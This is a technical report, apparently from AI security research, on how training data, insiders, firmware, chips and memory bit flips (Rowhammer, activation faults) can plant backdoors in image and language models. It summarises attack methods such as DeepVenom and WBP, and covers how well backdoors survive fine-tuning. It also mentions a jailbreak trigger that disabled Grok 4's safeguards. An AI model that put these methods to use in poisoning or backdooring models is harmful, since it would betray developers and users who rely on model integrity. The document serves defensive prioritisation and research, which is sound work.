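It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that their attack grew stronger with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for a milder effect. Researchers used public discussions to plant a preference for one name over another. After fine-tuning, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million or 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. All these models are far smaller than the leading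 ones.

Filtering is a limited defense because an attacker can submit more poisoned documents to make up for those it catches. If a filter catches 99.9% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must submit 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that these would make up only about 0.0003% of the data for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens.

An insider needs much less poison. The fine-tuning set in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning just 90 of those 4,500 (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. An insider can also study the company's filters and write examples that will pass them.

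### Comparing the routes

Entries in italics in the table are inferences from how each attack works. The rest come from Banerjee and Aarne, with three exceptions. Hu and colleagues tested the knowledge needed to poison public data, Clements and Lao describe the chip trojan's point of entry, and the $60 estimate comes from another source.

| Route | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Cost | Risk of exposure |
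|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned public data | None inside the company | No details of the training method | About $60 for 0.01% of one image dataset | *Low at first, but the poison stays in the stored data* |
| Insider | Direct access to data and training machines | Internal systems and gaps in monitoring | *Little money* | Prosecution and civil claims if caught |
| Stolen credentials | An employee's account | *The data pipeline, which the attacker can study once inside* | *Modest for a skilled group* | *Access logs may reveal the intrusion* |
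| Malicious firmware | *A supplier's update system, or full control of a server* | *The firmware, and where the training run keeps its data in memory* | *High, unless the attacker already has a suitable tool* | *Low during training, but a firmware check may find the code* |
| Chip trojan | A company that helps design or make the chip | *The circuit, and how customers will train on it years later* | *Very high* | *Low in ordinary tests, but the altered circuit remains as evidence* |

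Banerjee and Aarne divide most integrity attacks into two stages. The attacker first breaks into the developer's systems, then uses that access to change the model. Poisoning public data skips the first stage, but a firmware attacker has to complete both, and the first is unusually hard.

However, the ease of poisoning training data also helps the firmware attacker. Someone who controlled a device with access to training batches could use it to replace a few ordinary examples with poisoned ones. Training on those examples would then create the backdoor, so the attacker would not need to calculate new weights. If a few hundred or a few thousand replacements were enough, this attack would be much simpler than steering a model through bit flips. No one in the work described here has tried it.

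### The record of real cases

Neither Banerjee and Aarne's report nor Banerjee's post on the subject describes a backdoor planted through training hardware. Neither is a survey of incidents, so this is weak evidence that none has occurred. The cases they and others describe involve data or code.

Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public code repositories. In his post, Banerjee describes a different case. Grok 4 had trained on posts from the social network X, including many of Pliny's prompts for getting around safety training, so typing "!Pliny" was enough to switch off the model's safeguards. Banerjee calls this inadvertent and says he knows of no evidence that Pliny has been secretly poisoning public repositories, which is hard to reconcile with the report's account of DeepSeek.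 The Grok case is good evidence that public text can create a working backdoor in a commercial model, but not that anyone has done so deliberately.

The clearest insider case is at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company accused a doctoral intern of tampering with the code of a model-training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance dismissed him that August and sued for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Fortune (2024) reports social media claims that the damage reached $10 million, but ByteDance said its official projects were unaffected. No one alleged a backdoor, but the case suggests how much harm one junior employee with ordinary access might do.

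### If the easier routes close

Those who worry about hardware can reply that the public record misses many attacks. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Banerjee makes a similar point about sabotage, since victims are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. But secrecy also hides data poisoning and insider attacks, so it does not by itself make hardware a higher priority. A better argument is that hardware attacks would leave less evidence. Poisoned documents remain in the stored dataset, where investigators can find them years later, while a batch altered in memory is gone by the next training step.

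Attackers may also change their methods as defences improve. If laboratories vet their data and staff well, a determined state will look for another way in. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of attack does not make up for gaps elsewhere. Cost also deters states less than it deters other attackers. RAND points out that a state which already maintains a hacking tool pays little extra to use it again.

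Even so, Banerjee and Aarne note that states have a finite supply of undisclosed software flaws and may not want to use them on less important targets. Poisoning data is still easy, and as long as it is, an attacker has little reason to attack the chips as well. Banerjee and Aarne cite a method called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

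This is a reason to spend on data and insiders first, but not to delay hardware work until those problems are solved. Chips take years to design, so a laboratory that waited would remain exposed to hardware attacks for years after it had closed the easier routes. Some of the early spending would help with both, because limiting who can reach the training machines also limits who can install firmware on them.

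## Can faults in a model's activations teach it a backdoor?

The value of protecting training hardware depends partly on whether faults can teach a model something the attacker chose or can only damage it. Several research groups have tried to teach image classifiers a backdoor by disturbing their activations. They change some activations in the same way whenever the network trains on images from one class, the target class, without altering the images or labels. Since the disturbance appears only with that class, the network can learn to treat it as a sign of the class, much as it treats a beak as a sign of a bird. After training, the attacker causes no more faults, but looks for a picture or patch that produces similar activations in the finished model. The model then reports the target class whatever else the picture shows.

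The disturbance has to coincide with the target class more often than chance. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so the odds that a random image belongs to the target class are 1 to 9. If a share *p* of the disturbed images belong to that class, the disturbance multiplies those odds by 9p/(1 − p). The factor is 81 at p = 0.9 and 9 at p = 0.5. An attacker who disturbs images at random gets p = 0.1 and a factor of 1, so the disturbance does not help the network predict any class.

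Even if the faults hit only pictures of the target class, the loss does not determine how the network should classify a picture of another class with the same disturbance, because training includes no such examples. An experiment is needed to find out how the network classifies them.

### Bit flips in feature maps

Cai and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2022. They took five image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained them for ten more epochs (passes through the data) on a smaller dataset. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, for three models and SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, for the other two. In each batch of 64 images, they picked one image from the target class and flipped one bit in every channel of its feature map. Each channel is a grid of activations that responds to a different visual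 feature. They flipped the sixth exponent bit, presumably counting from the top, which would turn an activation of 0.1 into 1.6.

Each value in a feature map depends on only part of the picture, and that part grows from layer to layer. The researchers therefore looked for a late layer whose values still depended on an area no larger than the planned trigger, a 22-by-22-pixel square covering about 1% of the picture. To design the trigger, they started with a black square and went through its pixels one at a time, testing each in black and white on the finished model and keeping the color that gave more confidence in the target class. Three rounds of this take about 2,900 queries.

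On average, the triggers worked on 99.98% of images, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.60%. Nearly all of that loss came from SqueezeNet, the smallest model, which lost 2.8 points. The others changed by 0.2 points or less.

A search like this can also find a patch that fools an ordinary model, because it only maximises confidence in the target class and never checks whether the patch reproduces the disturbed activations. The researchers therefore ran it on an untampered model as well. The resulting patch succeeded less than 25% of the time, so the faults account for most of the effect.

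The attack also worked with fewer faults. For one of the models, VGG16, the researchers reduced the share of disturbed batches from 100% to as little as 5%, and the model still learned the backdoor at 10%. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and each epoch had 782 batches. Disturbing every batch therefore affects about 16% of the target-class images in each epoch, while disturbing a tenth of them affects about 1.6% of those images.

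The researchers simulated the flips during these training runs and allowed only one per 4-kilobyte page of memory, a typical limit for Rowhammer. They used real hardware only to map the vulnerable cells in several modules of DDR3, an older type of main memory. The default attack needs dozens of pages that can flip at the same position, and the less vulnerable modules might not have enough of them. In further simulations on two models, the researchers spread the flips over as many as 64 positions, and the attack's success hardly changed.

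### Skipped activation functions

Other researchers have disturbed the ReLU function, which many networks apply after each layer's sums. ReLU(x) = max(0, x) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a fault makes the processor skip a particular instruction, the output is zero whatever the input. In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to read the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset and forced ReLU outputs to zero during training for a random half of the target-class images.

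To use the backdoor, the attacker needs a picture that makes the same neurons output zero without a fault. For a neuron *j* in the first layer, with weights w_j and a constant b_j, the picture x must satisfy

w_j · x + b_j ≤ 0.

An attacker who knows these weights can use standard software to solve the inequalities for all the faulted neurons at once, and can also require the resulting image to resemble a chosen one. Breier and colleagues used icons, such as an aeroplane. Any picture that satisfies the inequalities can serve as the trigger, rather than one fixed patch, so triggers are hard to block by listing known examples.

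The researchers trained 100 fully connected networks, one for each combination of ten target digits and ten proportions of faulted neurons. For each network, they tried to make 12 pictures that would fool it, solving a set of inequalities for each picture. Only 34 of the 1,200 sets had no solution. With 25 or more faulted neurons, between 60% and 100% of the pictures fooled the network. Accuracy on normal digits was between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% without faults. A convolutional network, the type more common in image recognition, was harder to attack. Eight of 12 pictures fooled it when 20% of its ReLUs were faulty, and all 12 did at 40%, but from 60% upwards the inequalities had no solution.

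Untampered networks mostly classified similar pictures as several different digits, with low confidence. The exact figures are doubtful because some reported confidences, such as 2.3%, are below 10%, the minimum a ten-class network can give its top choice.

*DeepBaR* (Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues, 2024), by a team that overlaps with the earlier one, extended the method to much larger networks. The researchers took three models trained on ImageNet and continued training them on the same dataset, setting every ReLU output in one layer to zero for 90% of the target-class images. Inequalities become too hard to solve behind many layers, so they made each triggering picture by adjusting the pixels of an ordinary photograph over at most 200 steps, pushing the faulted layer's outputs towards zero while keeping the picture similar to the original. The changes are hard to see, but the attacker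 needs the model's weights to compute them.

| Model | Extra epochs | Success, early layer | Success, middle layer | Success, deep layer | Deep layer, with confidence above 10% | Accuracy without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1 | 6.9% | 46.0% | 98.3% | 97.1% | 72.4%, 72.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 7.2% | 46.4% | 70.4% | 46.5% | 76.1%, 74.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 13.9% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 76.1%, 75.2% |
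| DenseNet-121 | 1 | not tested | not tested | 3.8% | 0% | 74.4%, 73.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 10 | not tested | not tested | 88.9% | 0% | 74.4%, 74.5% |

These are averages over three target classes. The headline figure of 98.30% comes from a deep layer of VGG-19, and attacks on early layers mostly failed. For the ten-epoch ResNet-50 attack, the paper reports 82.25% in its text but 97.94% in its table. Martínez-Mejía and colleagues rank their method slightly above DeepVenom, which flips bits in the weights, though the two attacks used partly different networks.

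The table probably also reflects how easy the backdoor was to learn. If a whole layer outputs zero, the weights that multiply its output get no gradient and do not change. The constants added afterwards do change, and the network learns which class to predict when it receives no information. In DenseNet-121, the faulted layer feeds almost directly into the final classification, so only the thousand constants, one per class, could adapt. This would explain why the model usually predicted the target class but never with more than 10% confidence. The flips that Cai and colleagues used leave most of the information about the picture in place, so their result is better evidence of whether a network will learn a specific disturbance.

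*DeepBaR* doesn't report how often the same pictures fool untampered models. This is a weakness because ordinary adversarial images can also fool untampered models, and the paper lists success rates above 99% for them. However, the search for a triggering picture looks for one that makes a layer output all zeros, and uses the target class at most to decide when to stop. An untampered model would be unlikely to pick that one class out of a thousand, so the faults are still the most likely explanation.

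Both teams simulated the faults in software. Researchers had earlier used a laser to cause the same fault on a microcontroller, but the network running on it had already been trained.

Martínez-Mejía and colleagues propose countering the backdoor with adversarial training, in which the developer adds triggering pictures with their correct labels to the training data. They trained one backdoored VGG-19 on 1,000 such pictures and 34,745 ordinary ones. The attack's success rate fell to about 5.33% on roughly 3,000 triggering pictures. They claim this result for every architecture but describe the experiment for only one model and one target class. They also don't mention making new triggering pictures against the retrained model, as a real attacker would. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra training alone, since Breier and colleagues expected any retraining without faults to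 disable their backdoor. A developer who doesn't know which layer and class the attacker chose would also have trouble making the right pictures.

### A later extension with physical faults

The closest thing to an independent replication is *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers overwrote one value in a feature map for 10% of the training images and relabelled those images as class 7. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the trained networks output class 7 in every test where that value appeared, and their accuracy on clean images stayed close to normal.

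The researchers then put the networks on a microcontroller and used physical faults to produce the value while the networks ran. Electromagnetic pulses aimed at the feature maps caused the right fault in 6% to 20% of attempts, and brief disturbances of the power supply did so almost every time. Every correct fault set off the backdoor. This is good evidence that a network can learn to respond to one internal value, and that real faults can be repeatable enough to produce it.

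However, the disturbance during training was still produced in software, and the relabelling made the task easier. The network was trained on disturbed pictures of other classes labelled 7, so it had to learn to output 7 whenever the disturbance was present, whatever the picture showed. An attacker who works only through activations cannot change the labels, so the attack depends on the network learning the same rule without such examples.

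### Finding the right class and causing enough faults

In a real attack, the hardest part may be knowing when to cause a fault. Cai and colleagues assume an attacker who runs an ordinary program on the victim's machine and knows nothing about the training data, yet can cause faults in the feature maps of one class. They do not explain how the attacker would target that class. A Rowhammer program cannot read the memory it disturbs, and training software usually shuffles the images. The other two attacks also depend on knowing when to cause a fault, and Breier and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can watch the training inputs.

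A compromised device with access to the training batches could read the labels, but swapping in poisoned examples would be simpler. A trojan inside the processor might recognise the class from the activations, since the later layers of a pre-trained network already separate the classes fairly well, but its designer would not know the customer's model in advance. Disturbing activations therefore makes most sense for an unusual attacker who can tell which class the machine is processing but cannot alter the examples.

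The attacks also involve many faults. The default attack on VGG16 makes 64 flips in each of 7,820 batches, about 500,000 in total, or 50,000 if it disturbs only a tenth of the batches. Each flip must occur after the processor has written the feature map and before the next layer reads it. Zeroing one of the last convolutional layers of VGG-19 affects about 100,000 outputs per image, or well over 100 million per epoch for a class of about 1,300 training images. Separate glitches could hardly produce so many faults, but a malicious circuit that suppressed the whole operation might.

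### Why language models are different

During pretraining, a language model predicts each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, rather than from a small set of classes, and it processes thousands of positions at once. An attacker could disturb the activations before one particular token, but a backdoor that produces a single word is of little use. To get useful behaviour, the attacker would need hardware that could recognise a whole category of text, such as code with security flaws, and disturb the activations there. They would then have to hope that the model wrote similar code when the trigger appeared. The backdoor could also only produce behaviour that already exists in the clean data, whereas poisoned documents can contain whatever the attacker writes. Finding a trigger would be harder than for images too, because an attacker can adjust a pixel by small amounts but has to replace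 a whole word.

Post-training more closely resembles image classification, because much of it teaches the model when to refuse a request and when to comply. If the hardware disturbed the activations only in examples where the model should comply, the model might learn to comply whenever that disturbance appears, even with a harmful request. This is speculation, but the hardware would only need to tell two kinds of example apart.

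The nearest evidence from a language model is from research on a defence. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model with about 7 billion parameters on malicious advice while adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations at one layer. When the numbers were random, the model was still 98% as malicious after the addition was removed as it would have been if trained without it. If the model had tied the malicious behaviour to the addition, removing the addition should have removed much of the behaviour. However, every training example carried the same addition, so it gave the model no information about which response to learn. The factor in the odds above was therefore 1, and the image attacks would also have failed under that condition.

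Research on accidental faults suggests that corrupting activations is a poor way to influence a language model. Altenbernd and Wiesner found that flips in the forward pass had little effect on later learning, whereas flips in the backward pass produced gradients as large as 10^19, compared with a normal value of about 2. *LLM-PRISM* describes an activation error as "consumed and discarded". Such an error can still have a lasting effect on the weights, which Altenbernd and Wiesner found had changed after faults in every operation they tested. The queries and keys look like a more promising target, because Xia and colleagues found that faults there caused lasting deviations in a small model even when only 0.1% of the training steps were faulted. None of these experiments linked the faults to particular text, so the models had nothing to associate them with.

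### An experiment that could settle the question

Most of the software needed for a proper test exists. *LLM-PRISM* describes a tool that inserts realistic GPU errors into language-model training, based on more than 6,000 error patterns from simulated defects in NVIDIA's H100 chip. The user can set which GPU and layer to disturb, when and how often, and which bits to flip, but cannot target faults by the content of the text. If researchers added that setting, they could train one model with faults only on a chosen kind of text, another with the same number of faults on random text, and a third with no faults. They would then search for a trigger in all three with the same number of attempts, and repeat the search after safety training.

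The first model would have to be much easier to trigger than the other two, with no visible change in its loss. Researchers could also deliberately misplace some of the faults to learn how accurately an attacker must recognise the text. Software can put every fault exactly where the attacker wants it, so if the backdoor failed to form even then, the attack would have little chance on real hardware. If it did form, the attacker would still have to cause the faults on a real training machine.

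## Do flipped weight bits survive fine-tuning?

An attacker who flips bits in the weights does not need to know which class the machine is processing, because a changed weight affects every later input. But planning a useful flip requires knowing the weights, which the attacker cannot see and which change at every training step. Later training on clean data may also erase the backdoor. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that an attacker can overcome both problems when the victim fine-tunes a public model, but nobody has yet shown this for a language model.

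### One flip in a finished model

Attackers can plan bit flips much more easily once the weights are fixed. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that plants a backdoor in a trained image classifier by flipping a single bit. The attacker has a copy of the model and searches its last layer, where each weight links one internal feature to one class. Most of these weights lie between −1 and 1. The attacker picks one that will rise above 1 when an exponent bit is flipped, such as 0.75, which becomes 1.5. The new weight is much larger than those linking the same feature to other classes.

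The attacker then designs a faint pattern that drives the feature very high, say from 0.1 to 10. The altered weight then adds 10 × 1.5 = 15 to the target class's score, which is usually enough to make the model choose that class. On ordinary images the feature stays low, so the larger weight makes little difference. Across four datasets, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of triggered images and reduced accuracy by 0.06%. The attack needs both the flip and the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the pattern worked on only 14% of images without the flip, and the flip alone gave 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

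Li and colleagues also tested what happens if the owner retrains the model before the attacker flips any bits. After one epoch, the planned flips had an average success rate of 13% on CIFAR-10 and 1.4% on CIFAR-100, close to chance, even though the attacker also tried neighbouring exponent bits in each weight. The best combinations of weight and pattern still worked about 99% of the time, but the attacker would have to find them without seeing the new weights. Because the flips came after retraining, the test measures how quickly a plan becomes outdated, not how long a planted backdoor lasts. The researchers say that a flip in the final stage of training would become a permanent part of the saved model, but they did not test this.

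### Planning flips on a copy

In *DeepVenom*, Cai and colleagues attacked models while a victim was fine-tuning them. They first showed that methods designed for finished models fail in this setting. They fine-tuned their own copy of a public model, used two existing methods to choose which bits to flip, and made the same flips in the victim's copy at the end of its fine-tuning, when little training remained that could undo them. The backdoors worked more than 93% of the time on the researchers' own copies, but about 2% of the time on the victim's vision transformer, an image model with the type of architecture that language models use. Only 51% to 60% of the planned flips were possible, because many of the bits already had the intended value in the victim's copy.

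Everyone who fine-tunes the same public model starts from the same weights, and DeepVenom exploits this. The victim downloads a clean model, replaces its last layer with a randomly initialized one, and fine-tunes all the layers on clean data. The attacker knows the starting model and the task, has 5% of the victim's data, and runs an ordinary program on the same machine.

The attacker first fine-tunes five copies of the model, each with a different random last layer. The victim's last layer is unknown, so the attacker works with the layer before it and finds the neurons that respond more strongly to the target class than to others. The attacker designs a small patch that activates those neurons in all five copies, then searches for weight bits that strengthen this effect when flipped, without reducing accuracy on clean images. If the victim's copy has developed similar features, activating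 those neurons will raise its score for the target class, whatever the exact weights of its last layer are.

The search considers only the three lowest bits of the exponent. Fine-tuning changes each weight slightly, which is enough to change about half of the fraction bits by the end. The low exponent bits rarely change from 0 to 1 during fine-tuning, and flipping one that way multiplies the weight by only 2, 4 or 16. The attacker also keeps only bits that can flip in the same direction in all five copies. With these restrictions, nearly all the planned flips were possible in the victim's model.

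To counter forgetting, the attacker checks the local copies every 100 steps. If the backdoor's success rate has dropped below 97%, they find a few more flips and update the patch. The first round takes up to 20 flips, and later rounds usually take one or two. The result is a schedule of flips to carry out on the victim's machine.

Cai and colleagues tested four architectures on five datasets, with ten fine-tuning runs by the victim for each pairing. The last column of the table gives the worst result when the victim used a non-default learning rate or training algorithm.

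| Model and task | Flips | Success, patch alone | Success, patch and flips | Worst result with other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, traffic signs | 19 | 18.0% | 98.8% | 92.9% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 46.6% | 97.8% | 87.4% |
| ResNet18, house numbers | 11 | 53.5% | 95.8% | 58.0% |
| ResNet50, satellite images | 49 | 58.6% | 99.8% | 90.9% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 47 | 1.5% | 97.0% | 72.9% |

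The average success rate was 97.8%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.1% on average. In three of the five cases, the patch worked on about half of the images without any flips, so the flips account for only part of the success. The patch covered almost 10% of the image for the convolutional networks but only 0.5% for the transformer, where it had almost no effect without the flips. The transformer result is therefore the clearest evidence that the flips planted a backdoor.

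Li and colleagues provide some outside confirmation. They ran DeepVenom for comparison, using an implementation based on its published code, and got success rates of about 97% on four model-dataset pairs, with 21 to 39 bit flips on average. Planning the attack took them about 21 hours for CIFAR-10 and five days for ImageNet.

### Why one round of flips fades

When Cai and colleagues made only the first round of flips, the backdoor worked well at first, but its success rate had fallen to 51.5% on VGG16 and 36.5% on ResNet50 by the end of fine-tuning.

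The flipped weights probably moved very little. Adam, the training algorithm in the default setup, changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step, here 0.00002. If a flip raises a weight from 0.05 to 0.2, undoing it would take about 7,500 steps in the same direction, nearly the length of the CIFAR-10 run. More likely, small changes in millions of other weights add up and weaken the backdoor.

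A short calculation shows when this happens. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered inputs produce the attacker's answer, and let g_b be its gradient. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on clean data. One clean training step at learning rate η changes the weights by −ηg_c, so the backdoor loss changes by about

ΔL_b ≈ −η (g_b · g_c).

Training on clean data strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions and erases it if they point in opposite directions. If the gradients are at right angles, a single step has almost no effect on the backdoor, although their directions may change as training continues.

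Repeating the flips made the backdoor much more durable. After the full attack, the researchers continued fine-tuning ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and the vision transformer for half as long again, and the success rate fell by at most 1.3%. They did not repeat this test on ResNet18 with house numbers, where the backdoor was most fragile. There, a different training algorithm and a higher learning rate cut the success rate to 58.0%, barely above the 53.5% that the patch alone achieved under the default settings. They suggest that the backdoor weakened because the attack finished after only three rounds, leaving a long stretch of clean training.

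The attacker does not need precise timing. Starting the flips at almost any point in the first 90% of fine-tuning changed the final success rate by less than 2% on VGG16. The amount of the victim's data available to the attacker matters more, and with 1% of the dataset instead of 5%, the success rate fell to 48% on ResNet18 and 40% on the transformer.

The victim could also limit the damage by keeping every weight within the range that its layer had in the public model. This cut the success rate to 17.7% on VGG16, about what the patch achieved alone, and to 61.7% on ResNet18. But an attacker who planned for the limit could raise the rate back above 91% on both models with about three times as many flips.

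### A backdoor for an unknown task

In *WBP* (weight bit poisoning), Cai, Zhang and colleagues removed the need to know the victim's task. Their attacker has the public starting model and 256 images from ImageNet, but none of the victim's data. The attacker does not know the victim's classes, so it cannot target a particular one. Instead, the attack tries to make triggered images produce activations just before the last layer that are unlike those of normal images, so that the victim's new last layer misclassifies them.

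Earlier attacks on public models chose an unusual set of activations in advance and retrained the model until triggered images produced it. When the researchers tried this with bit flips on VGG16, 500 flips gave a success rate of only 1.8%. Retraining can adjust every weight by a small amount, whereas a few hundred flips are too coarse to produce one exact set of activations. WBP instead pushes the triggered activations away from the normal ones in whatever direction the available flips allow.

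The researchers measure the separation with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two groups of points. Take *m* clean images and *m* triggered ones. Let x_i be the activations from the *i*th clean image and y_i those from the *i*th triggered image. A function k gives the similarity of two sets of activations, from 1 if they are identical down towards 0 if they are far apart. Then

MMD² = (1/m²) × [Σ k(x_i, x_j) + Σ k(y_i, y_j) − 2 Σ k(x_i, y_j)],

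where each sum runs over all values of *i* and *j* from 1 to *m*. This is the average similarity within the clean group, plus the average similarity within the triggered group, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. If the groups are thoroughly mixed, the terms cancel and the result is near 0. If each group is tightly bunched and far from the other, the result approaches 2.

In each round, the attacker adjusts the patch and then chooses the flip that best increases this separation while keeping the activations of clean images close to those in the original model. Finally, the attacker drops flips that contribute little. On the victim's machine, the attacker makes one flip every 50 steps.

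| Model | Flips found | Flips after trimming | Average success after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 61 | 27 | 99.2% |
| ResNet18 (convolutional) | 27 | 11 | 99.6% |
| DenseNet121 (convolutional) | 37 | 26 | 98.4% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 58 | 16 | 99.5% |
| ViT (transformer) | 50 | 29 | 100% |
| DeiT (transformer) | 65 | 48 | 98.9% |

The researchers tested each model on four tasks. The success rate averaged 99.3% over all 24 combinations. The convolutional networks needed an average of 20 bit flips and the transformers 38. The researchers also gave the fixed-target method a better way of designing patches, but its success rate still averaged only 23.4% with 500 flips.

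These success rates are not directly comparable with DeepVenom's, because a DeepVenom backdoor has to produce the class the attacker chose, whereas WBP counts any wrong answer as a success. Four of the backdoored models assigned triggered images to a single class, which was different for each model. The attacker could discover that class only by testing the finished model. Such a backdoor might stop a car from recognising a stop sign, but the attacker could not decide in advance which sign the car would report instead.

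*WBP* does not report how often the patch works without the flips, but its test of a possible defence gives some idea. Locking the 1,000 most vulnerable weights, so that the system would reverse any flips in them, cut the success rate to 3.9% on ResNet18 and 1.8% on DenseNet121. The patch alone must therefore do very little on those two models. On VGG16 and EfficientNet, the same defence lowered the success rate by only about 30%, presumably because some of the flips fell outside the locked weights.

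WBP still had an average success rate of 97.5% when Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the four convolutional networks on traffic signs for 50,000 steps instead of 5,000. They report no such test for the transformers. Changing the learning rate and training algorithm had little effect in most cases, but the trimmed attack on DeiT fell to 74.4% at the highest learning rate they tried with Adam. DeepVenom's vision transformer also had its worst result at that rate. These results may matter for language models, which are also transformers. Converting a finished VGG16 to 8-bit weights, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs, lowered the success rate by less than 0.1%. Standard backdoor detectors also performed poorly against WBP.

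### What the attacker needs

Both attacks require the attacker to know the starting model. This is realistic if a company downloads an open model and fine-tunes it. A laboratory that trains its own model starts from random weights and keeps the later ones secret, so an outsider doesn't have the weights needed to plan the flips. Someone who had stolen a checkpoint could plan flips for the fine-tuning that followed, so protecting checkpoints from theft would also help protect against tampering.

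The attacker's program must also run on the victim's machine, as it might on a rented cloud server. A laboratory that runs only its own work on its own machines is much less exposed. An attacker with malicious firmware would not need Rowhammer, but would still have to choose changes that survive the rest of training. The search methods in *DeepVenom* and *WBP* could also help with that.

Cai and colleagues demonstrated DeepVenom on two desktop computers, one with DDR3 memory and one with DDR4. The models trained on CPUs, which keep the weights in main memory, and more than 99% of the attempted flips succeeded. For GPUs, the researchers only simulated the flips in software. The flips had to hit the copy of the weights that lasts through the whole run, because the training software resets its temporary copies at every step. The conference reviewers accepted the paper but doubted that an attacker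 could easily share the machine, obtain part of the dataset and follow the training's progress.

The number of cells an attacker can flip varies greatly between memory devices. According to *ROBBIN* (2026), a paper on Rowhammer backdoors in finished models, only about 0.05% of cells are vulnerable, and their positions vary between devices. A 4-kilobyte page has 32,768 bits, so about 16 would be vulnerable. If half of these flip in each direction, roughly one page in 4,000 has a cell that flips the right way at the exact position of a planned flip. A gigabyte would contain about 65 such pages, which is plenty for an attacker who can choose where the weights go. But other cells in the same page may also flip, and *ROBBIN* criticises earlier attacks for ignoring this.

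Less vulnerable memory could defeat the attack. Li and colleagues found 11,660 cells that could flip from 0 to 1 on their two test machines combined. If those cells were spread evenly over the 32,768 positions in a page, there would be only about a 30% chance of finding a suitable cell for any particular flip. OneFlip can still work because it needs only one flip and can use any of hundreds of weights (789 in the CIFAR-10 model). An attack that needs 11 to 49 particular flips would fail on such memory unless the attacker replanned it around the available cells.

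### Evidence from language models

Research on language models in 2025 and 2026 has tested parts of this attack, but not the whole. One part is whether flips planned on a public model still work after someone else has trained it further. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) chose damaging bits in three open language models, then flipped the same bits in models that other developers had built from them to answer questions about images. For Mistral-7B, one search method found 64 bits, 62 of which cut accuracy by at least half when flipped individually. In the image models built from Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 of the same bits did so. The bits found in Gemma-2-2B were mostly harmless both before and after the further training. The flips were simulated after training had ended, and they only damaged the models, which takes less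 precision than planting a backdoor.

Flips can also produce more specific behaviour in finished models. In *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small number of flips changed how models with 3 to 14 billion parameters treated chosen topics. One model favoured Coca-Cola over Pepsi and questioned climate change. This behaviour appears whenever the topic comes up, without a separate trigger, so it resembles a narrow secret loyalty more than a backdoor. *FlipVLA* (2026) reports backdoors with a trigger in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. When a particular object was present, the robots failed at their tasks 90% to 100% of the time, while success on normal tasks fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. In both studies, the weights were already fixed when the flips occurred.

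The evidence on whether backdoors last comes from attacks that changed the data or the weights through software. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, showed that a backdoor in a language model's weights could survive later fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) found that fine-tuning mainly changes the upper layers, so backdoors in the first layers last longer. An attacker choosing bits to flip might therefore do better to target the first layers.

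In more recent work, whether a backdoor survives depends heavily on how the attacker plants it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to refuse to answer when a trigger appeared in a film-review sentiment task. With an ordinary trigger made of rare tokens, the success rate in the Llama model fell from 87% to 4% after fine-tuning on clean examples of the same task. The researchers then chose trigger tokens to make the backdoor's gradient point in a similar direction to the clean task's gradient. The success rate started at 100% in all three models and was still 99% or 100% after further fine-tuning on programming and mathematics.

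This fits the formula for ΔL_b above, but not perfectly. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.60 with the new trigger and 0.20 with the ordinary one. According to the formula, a similarity of 0.20 should have strengthened the ordinary trigger's backdoor slightly, but its success rate in that comparison fell from 100% to 70%. One possible reason is that Cui and colleagues compared the gradients at the model's last layer, not across all the weights.

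They also tested BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by editing weights directly. Of the methods they tested, it is the closest to a hardware attack. Its initial success rates were lower, at 49% to 69%, but they hardly fell. In the two larger models, the rates stayed within a few points of their starting values after all the fine-tuning. Backdoors edited directly into the weights of language models may therefore survive fine-tuning better than carelessly chosen triggers learned from poisoned data. However, BadEdit can change many weights by exact amounts, while bit flips can only multiply a few weights by fixed factors.

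Fine-tuning can also change a backdoor without removing it. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent may still recognise the trigger but respond with a different action. Testing only for the original action would make such a backdoor seem gone.

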